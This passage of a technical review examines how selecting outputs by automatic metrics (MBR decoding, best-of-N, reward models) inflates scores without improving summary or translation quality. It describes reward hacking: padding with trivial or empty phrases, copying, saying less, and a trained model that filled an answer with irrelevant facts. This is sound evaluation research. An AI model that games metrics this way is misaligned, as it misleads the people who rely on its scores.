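$$\underbrace{\mathrm{var}(b) + \frac{\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon)}{M}}_{\text{expected error}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{var}(b) + \mathrm{var}(\varepsilon)}_{\text{their bias term}} - \underbrace{\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon)}_{\text{their diversity term}}$$

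Kamigaito and colleagues' bias term includes the noise as well as b. Their diversity term contains only noise, so disagreement among the pseudo-references can't offset b. They also prove that diversity vanishes as the bias term approaches zero, because scores that are all correct can't differ from each other.

Measuring the bias term properly would require human ratings of every candidate. *Theoretical Aspects of Bias and Diversity in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, therefore proposes a substitute called pseudo-bias, which replaces the human rating with the metric's own average score against human-written references. But that score also contains b, so b cancels out of the comparison. Pseudo-bias measures how well the pseudo-references substitute for human-written ones, and even a badly biased metric would have zero pseudo-bias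 if they were perfect substitutes. The translation experiments have the same limitation, since they used COMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings, as both the utility and the evaluation metric.

### What the convergence guarantees prove

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, prove that MBR decoding gets closer to the best possible output as the number of samples grows. They define "best" as the output with the highest expected utility against references drawn from a distribution of human-written texts. Regret is how far the chosen output falls short of that. With n samples, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

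$$\text{regret} \le \frac{A}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{B}{n} + 2W$$

Here A is 3√(log(1/δ)), which grows as δ gets smaller. B is 36√(d log d), where d is the number of values the utility uses to represent a text. The first two terms shrink as n grows, and halving the first takes four times as many samples. W is the Wasserstein distance between the human distribution and the model's, roughly the effort needed to turn one into the other. It represents the mistakes the model's samples share, and it doesn't depend on n.

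The regret is measured in units of the utility, so the theorem does not show whether a high score means a good text. Ichihara and colleagues address that question separately by assuming that the program has only an imperfect version of the true utility. The bound then gains a term proportional to the largest error in the utility, and this term remains no matter how many samples the program draws.

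The theorem also requires the utility to be an inner product, which means the metric must turn each text into a list of d numbers, multiply the two lists entry by entry, and add up the results. Ichihara and colleagues say that BERTScore qualifies but COMET and MetricX, two leading translation metrics, don't. Entailment doesn't qualify either, because swapping the two texts can change an entailment score but never changes an inner product. So the guarantee doesn't cover the utilities that matter most for factuality.

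Even where it applies, the bound is loose. Regret can't exceed 1 in this setting, because the utility lies between 0 and 1. The paper's simulations used four numbers per text, but a standard BERT model uses 768, and with that many the second term alone stays above 1 until n passes about 2,500. The bound shows which errors more samples can reduce, but a researcher can't use it to predict how well 64 samples will work.

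### When better scores mean worse summaries

In the normal model, selection always improves quality, though by less than the metric suggests. This result depends on how the metric's errors are distributed. Suppose a summariser produces three kinds of output. Accurate summaries make up 45% of its samples, have a quality of 1 and score 0.8 on the metric. Another 50% contain an error, have a quality of 0.5 and score 0.6. The last 5% are worthless, but something about their style gives them a score of 0.9. The program picks the highest-scoring summary, so it returns a worthless one whenever the batch contains one.

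| Candidates | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

The score rises all the way down the table. Quality improves at first, because selection filters out summaries with errors, but then collapses. Yet among random samples this metric has a correlation of 0.53 with quality, almost the same as the metric in the first example. A validation study that reported only correlations would not distinguish between the two metrics. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example, in which an output with a probability of 2% gets the highest score.

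The harm depends on how the metric's errors affect the ranking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) notes that adding the same constant to every score makes every score wrong but does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. Here, the metric ranks most of the samples correctly, but its one serious error is in the sample it ranks first.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out in *Whether or Where?* how the winner's quality changes in general as N grows, assuming that quality has an upper limit and that errors are independent of quality. With normal errors, the winner's quality approaches that limit. With Laplace errors, which are large more often, it levels off below that limit. With heavy-tailed errors, which are extreme even more often, it eventually falls back to that of a random candidate, because an extreme score is then far more likely to come from a huge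 error than from high quality.

Normally distributed errors can also do harm if their size depends on the output's quality. Gui and colleagues show that if the metric is most erratic on bad outputs, selection can end up worse than a random choice. If a metric gives good summaries fairly steady scores but bad ones anything from terrible to superb, then with enough candidates, the superb scores will mostly belong to bad summaries. In one of their simulations where selection failed this way, the metric still ranked pairs of outputs correctly 83% of the time.

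Such failures seem to be uncommon in practice. Gui and colleagues examined learned scoring models on public collections of answers, with 32 answers per question, and found few cases where drawing more candidates reduced accuracy, all in code generation. In a separate test with up to 256 answers to mathematics problems, one scoring model failed when it was given the answers without the questions, and accuracy fell six percentage points from its peak. None of the tasks was summarisation. Many factuality scores also have a fixed maximum, so they can't strictly have heavy tails. But selection depends only on the ranking, so a few bad summaries with scores close to the maximum are enough to cause the same problem.

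### The parallel with reward models

The best evidence on heavy selection comes from reward models, which predict how much people will like an output. Developers use them to train language models or to choose among a model's outputs. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models serve the same purpose as evaluation metrics and that researchers repeat the same mistakes with both. Researchers in the two fields rarely learn from each other, and fewer than 10% of their citations are to the other field.

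Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far selection can go before it backfires. Human ratings of so many outputs would have cost too much, so a large reward model supplied the "gold" score instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used them to pick the best of n outputs, and checked the gold score of the chosen output. As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. The curve they fitted to the results for n up to 1,000 also predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

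Gao and colleagues derive the same var(q)/var(m) share for normal errors. They point out that such errors alone could never make the gold score fall, so the decline must have another cause. They mainly suspect that selection finds outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the model learns to reward length even beyond the point where it helps. The gold score declined less with larger reward models.

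In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a similar experiment with a stronger gold model and up to 8,192 outputs per prompt. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the smaller model. Their theory of noisy selection among independent normal variables predicts this growth, so the result supports the normal model as a description of the gains before the decline. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because log M without the square root fitted nearly as well in several of the tests.

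MBR decoding for summarisation typically uses far fewer candidates than these experiments, which offers some protection. Gui and colleagues show that selection from N candidates depends almost entirely on roughly the top 1/N of the score distribution, so rarer defects have little effect. A batch of 16 would contain a worthless but overrated sample about 1.6% of the time if one sample in 1,000 were like that, and 56% of the time if one in 20 were, as in the example above. The danger at ordinary batch sizes therefore comes from errors the metric makes on a few per cent of a model's everyday output.

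## Which weaknesses of factuality metrics does selection exploit?

Researchers have found many systematic errors in factuality metrics. Some researchers edited summaries in ways that should not change the score, and others searched for the highest-scoring output and examined it.

### A reference-free metric can act as a text generator

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, begin by noting that a reference-free metric is formally similar to a text generator, since both score possible outputs for a given input. A generator also searches for a high-scoring output, so adding a search to the metric turns it into a generator. The search needs no human-written references, so anyone can run it on new documents.

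They tried this with three metrics. Prism-src scores a translation by its probability under a translation model, so they ran beam search with that model. They used COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference, to rerank a translation system's outputs. For QuestEval, they built summaries by repeatedly adding the source sentence that raised the score most. Each method beat every other system in the comparison on the metric it optimised. On German-to-English translation, reranking scored 0.478 on COMET-QE, while the best competing system scored 0.347.

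Reference-based metrics rated many of these outputs as average or worse. One German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover, and the German word for "hangover" also means "tomcat". Prism-src gave the human translation −1.6 and gave a higher score, −0.4, to a translation in which the man "has only one powerful cat".

The summarisation result is less clear. On one of the two datasets, the summaries that maximised QuestEval were among the worst on ROUGE-2, which counts two-word sequences shared with a human summary. These summaries were probably faithful, because they consisted of sentences copied from the article. Their low ROUGE-2 scores suggest that the content was poorly chosen, but no human raters checked this. Nearly all the systems in both datasets also scored higher on QuestEval than the human-written summaries did.

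Deutsch and colleagues conclude that reference-free metrics are useful for diagnosing a model's behaviour but shouldn't be used to measure progress. They acknowledge that this advice is hard to apply to faithfulness, because a human-written summary has no obvious role in checking whether another summary is true to its source. They offer no alternative for such cases.

### Copying from the source

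A summariser can easily stay faithful by copying from its source. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) measured how much copying helps on Gigaword, a dataset that pairs the first sentences of news articles with their headlines. They split the training examples into quarters by how much of the headline came from the article, trained a separate BART model on each quarter, and had people judge the results.

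| Training data | Words also in the source | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| All examples | 76.1% | 83.3% |

More copying did make the summaries more faithful, so a metric that rewards copying is not wrong on average. But anyone can get this improvement by choosing different training data, so Ladhak and colleagues compare each new system with what copying alone would achieve. Loss Truncation, a method that removes training examples the model fits badly, raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2% and the share of copied words to 79.6%. Interpolating between the third and fourth rows gives a faithfulness of about 87.8% for that amount of copying, so by this standard the method did no better than extra copying would have.

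Some metrics correlate more strongly with copying than with faithfulness. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, examined two entailment-based metrics, FactCC and DAE, on CNN/DailyMail summaries from 16 systems. FactCC and DAE had correlations of 0.36 and 0.38 with human ratings, but 0.59 and 0.76 with density, the average length of the passages copied from the article. Density alone predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE did. Selecting with such a metric will tend to return the sample that copies the longest passages.

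Selection doesn't have to favour copying. Ladhak and colleagues also used the human judgements to pick, from the outputs of the four quarter models, a faithful summary with as little copying as possible. People judged 98.0% of these summaries faithful, though only 63.6% of their words came from the source. When a version of FactCC trained on the same kind of judgements chose among the four outputs by a similar rule, copying was about the same (64.6%) but faithfulness was only 84.2%. Much of that gap comes from the metric's errors, but some of it arises because the same human judgements both picked and graded the first set of summaries.

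### Saying less

Many factuality metrics measure only precision, so a summary can get a perfect score by making one safe statement and leaving out everything else.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions. They sampled ten answers to each question and scored them with VeriScore, which extracts claims and checks them against web search results. Answers with higher precision tended to be shorter because they left out unsupported statements. Training on pairs of better and worse answers can therefore teach a model to write much shorter ones, so they kept only pairs of similar length.

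Even when the reward also counted correct facts, the model could raise its score with irrelevant ones. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details about his work weren't readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues later added a third component to the reward, which compares each answer with the original model's for quality and relevance. Training optimises much harder than choosing among 16 summaries does, but the preference for short answers already appeared with ten samples.

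A summary can also say less by being general, but some metrics can penalise this instead of rewarding it. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six metrics on summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. For the stories and judgments, sentences that resembled many parts of the document generally scored lower than sentences about a specific point. They attribute this to the metrics comparing each sentence with a few short passages, when the evidence for a broad statement is scattered across the document. They had no human labels, so the broad sentences may also have contained more errors. If the explanation is right, selection would favour a summary that reports one incident over one that covers the whole story. For the computer science papers, where each summary covers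 several documents, broad sentences scored higher on many metrics.

### Length and padding

Whether a longer summary scores higher depends on how the metric combines the scores of individual claims. Suppose one of a summary's four claims is false and the metric correctly scores each claim as 1 or 0. Adding four true claims raises an average like FENICE's from 0.75 to 0.875, while a minimum like FIZZ's stays at 0.

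But the minimum penalises length when the checking is imperfect. If the metric wrongly rejects one true claim in 20, and these errors are independent, an accurate summary with three claims passes 86% of the time and one with eight claims passes 66% of the time. Selecting by the average therefore encourages padding, while selecting by the minimum encourages brevity. (For MENLI, Soetedjo and colleagues also found a correlation with length.)

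Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that padding can raise FActScore, which splits a biography into claims and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. Biographies by Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 54.0%. After the model was trained to make trivially true statements, such as that a footballer plays football, its biographies scored 83.0%. Those by GPT-2, a 2019 model with far less factual knowledge, scored 82.2% after the same training. In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in a set of biographies and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies outscored the originals.

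Jiang and colleagues address this by counting only claims that are informative and don't repeat each other. The change lowered the trivial biographies' scores to 36.2% for Mistral and 0.7% for GPT-2, while the ordinary biographies still scored 49.6%. They built their texts to exploit the metric and checked them against Wikipedia, so the numbers don't carry over directly to summarisation.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found that padding also raises scores when the metric checks a summary against its source, even if the padding contains no facts. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the top-scoring fifth of summaries under each metric, and found "document discusses" among them. They then added the fragment "the document discusses" to other summaries. In a separate test, they added a sentence asserting that the summary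 agreed with the document.

These additions raised scores by 0.10 to 0.15 on SummaC and on three metrics trained specifically to check or evaluate text: UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Correcting real factual errors had a similar effect on the trained metrics and none on SummaC. In one hand-picked example, the claim that water has "structural memory" scored 0.005 on MiniCheck, and 0.49 with the fragment added. Adding an unrelated sentence from the source to an inaccurate summary also raised most metrics' scores, often by as much as correcting the error did.

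Ramprasad and Wallace answer the objection that the metrics were not designed for padded texts like these by arguing that researchers present the metrics as suitable for any document and summary. The phrase also came from existing summaries that had scored well, so a summariser can produce it even if nobody intends to cheat, and selection will then make it more common. Suppose that a fifth of a model's summaries contain such a phrase and that it raises their scores by one standard deviation. If the scores otherwise vary randomly and are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates contains the phrase about 55% of the time. The selected summaries have a higher average score but are no more factual.

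Length can mislead reward models too. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes a long, wrong answer to a mathematics problem that scored higher than 99.8% of all responses. The paper suggests that this effect gets worse with more candidates, because a larger batch contains more elaborate answers.

### Wrong numbers and names

Editing tests reveal only the weaknesses a researcher thinks to test. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used MBR decoding to find others. They sampled 100 translations of each sentence, used COMET to select one, and compared the selections with those made using chrF++ and BLEU, which count shared characters or words. In one example, the source says a musician left his band in 1970, but the translation selected using COMET says 1980.

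Amrhein and Sennrich then counted such errors in about 2,000 sentences translated between English and German. Number errors affected 4.4% of the numbers when BLEU was the utility and 4.6% with chrF++, compared with 7.2% for an older version of COMET and 16.6% for a newer one. They noticed that COMET could choose a wrong number even when most of the samples had the right one. In such cases the pseudo-references were good enough, and the error came from the metric.

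To measure the cause, they took a good translation, changed one number, name or ordinary noun, and recorded how much COMET's score fell.

| What they changed | Average fall against model samples | Average fall against human references |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.037 | 0.068 |
| Name | 0.068 | 0.123 |
| Ordinary noun | 0.232 | 0.360 |

For comparison, the scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average when the pseudo-references were model samples. A wrong number therefore lowered the score by only about a third as much as ordinary variation in wording changed it. Better references made COMET more sensitive, but changes to numbers still affected the score much less than changes to nouns. Amrhein and Sennrich also retrained COMET on 61,000 examples that paired altered numbers and names with lower scores, which reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

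COMET measures general translation quality, so metrics designed to detect factual errors, such as Chen and Eger's entailment metrics, should do better. But MBR decoding picks out the cases a metric gets wrong, so even a fairly small error rate can matter.

### Newer metrics and language-model judges

Some of these weaknesses have become less serious. Mujahid and colleagues tested a larger, seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck on seven kinds of edits that should preserve a summary's accuracy, including paraphrases and an added source sentence. Its scores changed little overall. AlignScore was less stable, and its scores on the legal texts fell sharply when summaries were paraphrased or shortened. The edits did not include empty phrases like "the document discusses".

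Ramprasad and Wallace found that MiniCheck and UniEval often gave a sentence a lower score when it was rewritten with a negation that kept its meaning. One such rewrite said that someone who had the date wrong "did not realize their ACT test was not on the day they thought". A year later, Mujahid and colleagues found the same weakness in UniEval in all three domains and in MiniCheck mainly in legal texts. Selection with these metrics would tend to reject accurate summaries worded this way.

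Padding affects language-model judges less. In Ramprasad and Wallace's tests, empty phrases hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's scores, and it consistently scored corrected summaries higher. But it relies partly on what it learned in training instead of on the source. When documents were altered to support false claims, in 3.1% of cases it scored a true claim that contradicted the document above the false claim that the document supported. With unaltered documents, it scored the unsupported claim higher in only 0.2% of cases. Selection with such a judge could favour a summary that silently corrects its source.

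Larger models have not solved the problem. Gehrmann asked several language models whether summaries in SEAHORSE, a large collection of human ratings, were attributable to their articles. Their best correlation with the human labels was 0.50, compared with 0.59 for a smaller model trained on the same kind of data. The language models matched the human labels 70% to 74% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer in 89% of cases, but two judges with that accuracy would agree in only about 60% if their errors were independent. The two models seem to make many of the same mistakes, although some of these may be errors in the human labels, since the human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

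*Averaging Bias* (2026) compares language-model judges with a human annotator on 492 individual sentences. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. Even at a 10% error rate, a judge whose errors were independent would get at least one sentence wrong in 34% of four-sentence summaries, and selection can exploit those errors.

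### Why good rankings of ordinary outputs are not enough

A metric with known flaws may still rank ordinary outputs well. COMET's insensitivity to numbers matters less for beam search translations, which contained fewer errors in numbers than the translations chosen by MBR decoding. Deutsch and colleagues maintain that Prism-src is biased towards systems whose translations resemble its own, but accept that a 2021 study by Sweta Agrawal and others found no evidence that it ranks those systems too highly.

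This defence works for a metric that is only used to grade outputs, but selection uses the metric to compare outputs that are already similar in the ways it measures best. In 2022, Durmus and colleagues demonstrated the effect of restricting comparisons in this way by checking how often each metric agreed with human ratings about which of two summarisation systems was more faithful. They did this first for all 16 systems and then only for those that people rated as highly faithful and that copied relatively little.

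| Metric | All pairs of systems | Faithful systems with little copying |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| New metric trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

FactCC and DAE ranked the full set of systems well because copying separated good systems from bad ones. Among systems that copied similar amounts, they did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. That group contains few systems, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and the results compare whole systems rather than several summaries of one document. But the new metric's better result suggests that reliance on copying was a large part of the problem.

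Selection imposes a similar restriction through the score itself. In the earlier notation, a candidate's score m is its quality q plus an error e. Among candidates with the same high score,

$$q = m - e$$

so any difference in quality comes from an equal and opposite difference in error. The metric may have been very useful for getting a candidate into this group, but its score contains no further information about which member of the group is best. An accuracy figure for ordinary outputs mostly reflects easier comparisons, between candidates with clearly different scores.

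Standard validation can also miss the weakness. When Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET to penalise wrong numbers and names, its average correlation with human ratings of translation systems changed by no more than 0.006. That correlation alone would have given a researcher no reason to prefer the retrained version for selection. An earlier test had also been reassuring, because COMET mostly scored a correct human translation above one with altered numbers. A small penalty for a wrong number is enough to decide between two otherwise good translations, but not among 100 samples that differ in many other ways.

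Better candidates make validation harder still, because the remaining errors are rarer and subtler. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) tested two language-model judges on sentences generated from structured facts. On output from T5-Large, an older model, each judge found 11 of the 14 outputs that a manual check had marked as unfaithful. On output from Nemotron-3-Ultra, a much stronger model, the manual check found nine unfaithful outputs. One judge found one of them, the other found none, and nearly all the outputs they flagged were faithful. Human annotators also agree less on difficult text. In the FEQA study by Durmus and colleagues, agreement about the faithfulness of BertSum's sentences fell from 95% on CNN/DailyMail to 70% on XSum, where the summaries copy far less from the source.

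## How far does the optimised metric rise above the others?

Researchers rarely know the true quality of the outputs, which they would need to calculate the inflation exactly. Most studies instead estimate it by selecting outputs with one metric, scoring them with several, and measuring how much more the first metric rises than the others. Nearly all of this work is on machine translation, but one recent study repeats the measurement on XSum.

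### Length and word choice depend on the utility

Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether MBR decoding cures some known faults of beam search. They drew up to 100 samples per sentence and tried versions of BLEU, chrF and METEOR as the utility. No utility scored best on every metric, and the way to score well on a given metric was to optimise a closely related one.

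The utility also determined how long the translations were. chrF counts shared character sequences, and a setting controls how much it weights recall (covering the reference) against precision (adding nothing extra). These are the average lengths from German to French:

| French text | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|
| Human translation | 20.2 |
| Random sample | 20.0 |
| Beam search | 19.6 |
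| MBR, chrF weighted towards precision | 18.0 |
| MBR, chrF with equal weights | 19.4 |
| MBR, chrF weighted towards recall | 20.9 |
| MBR, chrF weighted more heavily towards recall | 21.9 |

The samples were about the right length, but selecting from them produced translations 11% too short or 9% too long, depending on one setting. Müller and Sennrich tried to remove the bias by scoring each pair of texts in both directions and taking the harmonic mean, but the translations were still shorter than the human ones. They also note that recall-weighted chrF had correlated best with human judgements in earlier work, which doesn't make it the best utility.

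MBR decoding also overused common words, though less than beam search did, while random samples used rare and common words about as often as they should. Müller and Sennrich explain that a rare word appears in few samples, so a candidate that contains it matches few pseudo-references. In a summary, the rare word could be an important name.

MBR decoding was much better than beam search at avoiding abnormal outputs. When about 10% of the training examples had the source sentence in place of its translation, beam search copied the source around half the time and MBR decoding less than 10% of the time. Copies were rare among the samples, so they resembled few of the other samples.

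### Six metrics on the same translations

The group that built ConSUM has since measured the effect across a wider range of metrics. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) translated 2,037 English sentences into German with M2M100, a small model with 418 million parameters. They drew 256 candidates for each sentence and compared them with 4, 32 or 256 pseudo-references.

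Five metrics took turns as the utility: BLEU, chrF and the neural metrics BLEURT, COMET and BERTScore. A sixth, COMETKiwi, is a reference-free relative of COMET and served only for evaluation. With 256 pseudo-references, the scores changed as follows, relative to sampled output without MBR decoding:

| Utility | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET | BERTScore | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | **+0.9** | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
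| chrF | +0.1 | **+2.0** | +1.0 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| BLEURT | −1.4 | −0.1 | **+7.4** | +2.0 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| COMET | −0.5 | +0.5 | +3.3 | **+8.0** | +0.9 | +4.9 |
| BERTScore | 0.0 | +1.0 | +0.9 | −0.1 | **+1.9** | −0.1 |

Each of the five metrics rose most when it was the utility. COMET gained 8.0 points when the program optimised it and only 2.0 when the program optimised BLEURT.

The value of a point differs between metrics, so comparisons along a row are harder to interpret. But Soetedjo and colleagues also report the highest score that any choice among the 256 candidates could have reached on each metric, which gives a rough common scale. Optimising COMET achieved 75% of the possible rise in COMET, 56% in COMETKiwi, 24% in BLEURT, 13% in BERTScore and 4% in chrF, while BLEU fell. The gain is smaller for metrics that are less like the utility, as expected if related metrics share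 errors.

On this scale, the effect is much less clear for the word- and character-based utilities. Optimising chrF achieved 13% of the possible rise in chrF and 16% of the possible rise in BERTScore. Soetedjo and colleagues conclude that every utility overfits, but the evidence is stronger for BLEURT and COMET than for BLEU and chrF.

Two variants of MBR decoding gave similar results. Probabilistic MBR decoding, which computes only some of the comparisons and estimates the rest, raised BLEURT by 6.9 points and lowered BLEU by 1.4 when BLEURT was the utility. Model-based MBR decoding, which weights the pseudo-references by the model's probabilities, raised COMET by 8.0 and lowered BLEU by 0.8 when COMET was the utility. In the opposite direction, German to English, standard MBR decoding with COMET raised COMET by 4.2 and lowered BLEU by 0.4, so the size of the effect varies a good deal even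 between the same two languages.

*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) found the same pattern from English to Chinese, where optimising a neural metric always lowered the word-overlap scores. It also tested two language-model judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, as utilities for translation between Chinese and English. Using either judge improved that judge's own scores but worsened the scores on every specialised translation metric.

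### Are the selected translations worse?

These results show that the metrics disagree, but not which is right. BLEU scores a good translation low if its wording differs from the reference, so a fall in BLEU alongside a rise in COMET could mean that the program found better translations. It could also mean that the program found translations with errors that COMET misses, such as wrong numbers. Only human raters could settle this, and the study has none. Soetedjo and colleagues say they left them out deliberately because they wanted to study overfitting, not improve quality. That is reasonable for showing that the metrics disagree, but it leaves open whether making them agree again improves the translations.

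Their summary measure standardises the scores on each metric across the decoding methods, then averages the metrics that did not serve as the utility. COMET, the utility with the largest rise on its own metric, also had the highest average of the five utilities on the other metrics, at 0.88 against 0.44 for chrF in second place. But COMET's average includes COMETKiwi, which shares much of its design, and this raises the average.

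Soetedjo and colleagues also argue that a larger search gives MBR decoding more chances to exploit the metric. This is plausible, and the normal model predicts that inflation grows with the number of candidates. But their experiment doesn't test it, because they kept the number of candidates at 256 and varied only the number of pseudo-references. For all five utilities, increasing the pseudo-references from 4 to 256 raised every off-target score.

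The chrF results show what the extra pseudo-references did:

| Pseudo-references | chrF | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.1 | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| 32 | +1.8 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| 256 | +2.0 | +0.1 | +0.6 |

All three metrics rose by about two points, so the gap between chrF and the others hardly changed. This is consistent with dividing the metric's error into noise, which averaging reduces, and bias, which it doesn't. Kamigaito and colleagues likewise use the law of large numbers to explain why more pseudo-references help. The results for the other utilities fit less well, since the gap widened with BLEURT and narrowed with BERTScore.

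In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) varied the number of candidates, up to 1,024 per sentence. With one of their translation models, about 60% of sentences reached at least 95% of their total gain by 128 candidates, while the rest kept improving. But the same samples served as candidates and pseudo-references, so both numbers grew together. Their main MBR results also use COMET as both the utility and the evaluation metric, and they warn that such gains may not carry over to other metrics. A direct test of the wider-search argument would add candidates while keeping the pseudo-references fixed, and track several metrics or human ratings.

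Choosing and grading translations with the same metric can affect other conclusions as well. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues tried to predict which sentences would benefit most from extra candidates. The translation model's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.69 with the gain under MBR decoding, but only 0.35 to 0.43 when COMETKiwi chose the translation and COMET graded it. They suspect that part of the difference arises because the MBR utility was also the evaluation metric.

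### The same measurement on XSum

For summarisation, Soetedjo and colleagues used a BART model trained on XSum and about 11,300 test articles, again with 256 candidates each. The utilities were BERTScore, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and an average of three ROUGE scores. The third of these, ROUGE-L, measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. With 256 pseudo-references, the changes were:

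| Utility | BERTScore | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | **+1.9** | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| ROUGE-1 | +0.7 | **+3.0** | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| ROUGE-2 | +0.7 | +1.6 | **+1.5** | +1.6 |
| Average of ROUGE scores | +0.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 | +2.0 |

Each metric again rose most when it was the utility. ROUGE-1 gained 3.0 points when it was the utility and 0.7 when BERTScore was, so an experimenter grading with ROUGE-1 would report about four times the gain by also selecting with ROUGE-1 instead of BERTScore. But the metrics conflicted less than in translation. The only score to fall was ROUGE-2, by 0.1, when BERTScore was the utility. Optimising the average of the ROUGE scores spread the gains more evenly.

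With only four pseudo-references, the results were much worse. Optimising BERTScore still raised it by 0.8 points, but lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.9, ROUGE-2 by 1.6 and ROUGE-L by 1.0. An evaluation that used only BERTScore would have shown an improvement. Optimising ROUGE-2 lowered all four scores, including ROUGE-2 itself.

All four metrics measure how similar a summary is to the human-written one, so none of them measures factuality. The experiment shows that the choice of utility skews the scores in summarisation too, but the size of the skew could be quite different for an entailment metric, or for one like FENICE that checks the summary against the article.

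### Filtering the table of comparisons

Soetedjo and colleagues propose a remedy called SVD-MBR. It cleans up the table of scores, which has a row for each candidate and a column for each pseudo-reference, before averaging the rows:

1. Subtract the average of the whole table from every entry and divide by the standard deviation of the whole table. This puts the scores on a common scale without changing the order of the row averages.
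2. Break the table into components with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique from linear algebra.
3. Keep the one, two or three largest components and discard the rest.
4. Add the remaining components together, average each row of the new table, and pick the candidate with the highest average.

In symbols, the decomposition writes the standardised score of candidate i against pseudo-reference j as

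$$z_{ij} = \sigma_1 a_{i1} b_{j1} + \sigma_2 a_{i2} b_{j2} + \sigma_3 a_{i3} b_{j3} + \dots$$

where the sizes σ are in decreasing order. Each component assigns one number a to every candidate and one number b to every pseudo-reference, then multiplies them. If only the first component remains, the row average is σ₁a_{i1} times the average of the b's. Each candidate then has a single grade, and the pseudo-references differ only in how much they count. The idea is that real agreement affects many entries in a regular way and ends up in the large components, while erratic scores for particular pairs end up in the small ones.

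Soetedjo and colleagues describe what the filter removes as metric bias, but it can't remove a bias that is the same against every pseudo-reference. Take the earlier split of a score into quality q, bias b and noise ε, and suppose there is no noise. Then

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i + b_i - \mu}{s}$$

where μ and s are the average and standard deviation of the table. Every column is identical, so the whole table is a single component, and the filter keeps all of it. For example, a metric that adds 0.1 to any summary containing "the document discusses" adds 0.1 along that summary's entire row, just as a real improvement would. The filter also keeps a mistake that all the pseudo-references share, because it affects every column in the same way. It can only remove errors that vary between pseudo-references, and averaging over 256 of them has already reduced those.

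### Small gains, and losses with some utilities

The results fit this account. The next table shows how much the filter changed the off-target average for English to German with 256 pseudo-references. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Utility | 1 component | 2 components | 3 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| chrF | −0.12 | +0.06* | +0.01 |
| BLEURT | +0.21* | +0.12* | +0.06 |
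| COMET | +0.01 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| BERTScore | +0.09* | +0.04* | +0.06* |

The best result came from using BLEURT with one component. BLEURT lost 1.0 point of its original 7.4-point rise, BLEU recovered 0.6 of the 1.4 points it had lost, and the other metrics rose by 0.1 to 0.2. On the off-target average, 327 translations improved, 235 got worse and 1,475 were unchanged. Going from 4 to 256 pseudo-references without the filter had raised the same average by 0.84, four times as much as the filter did.

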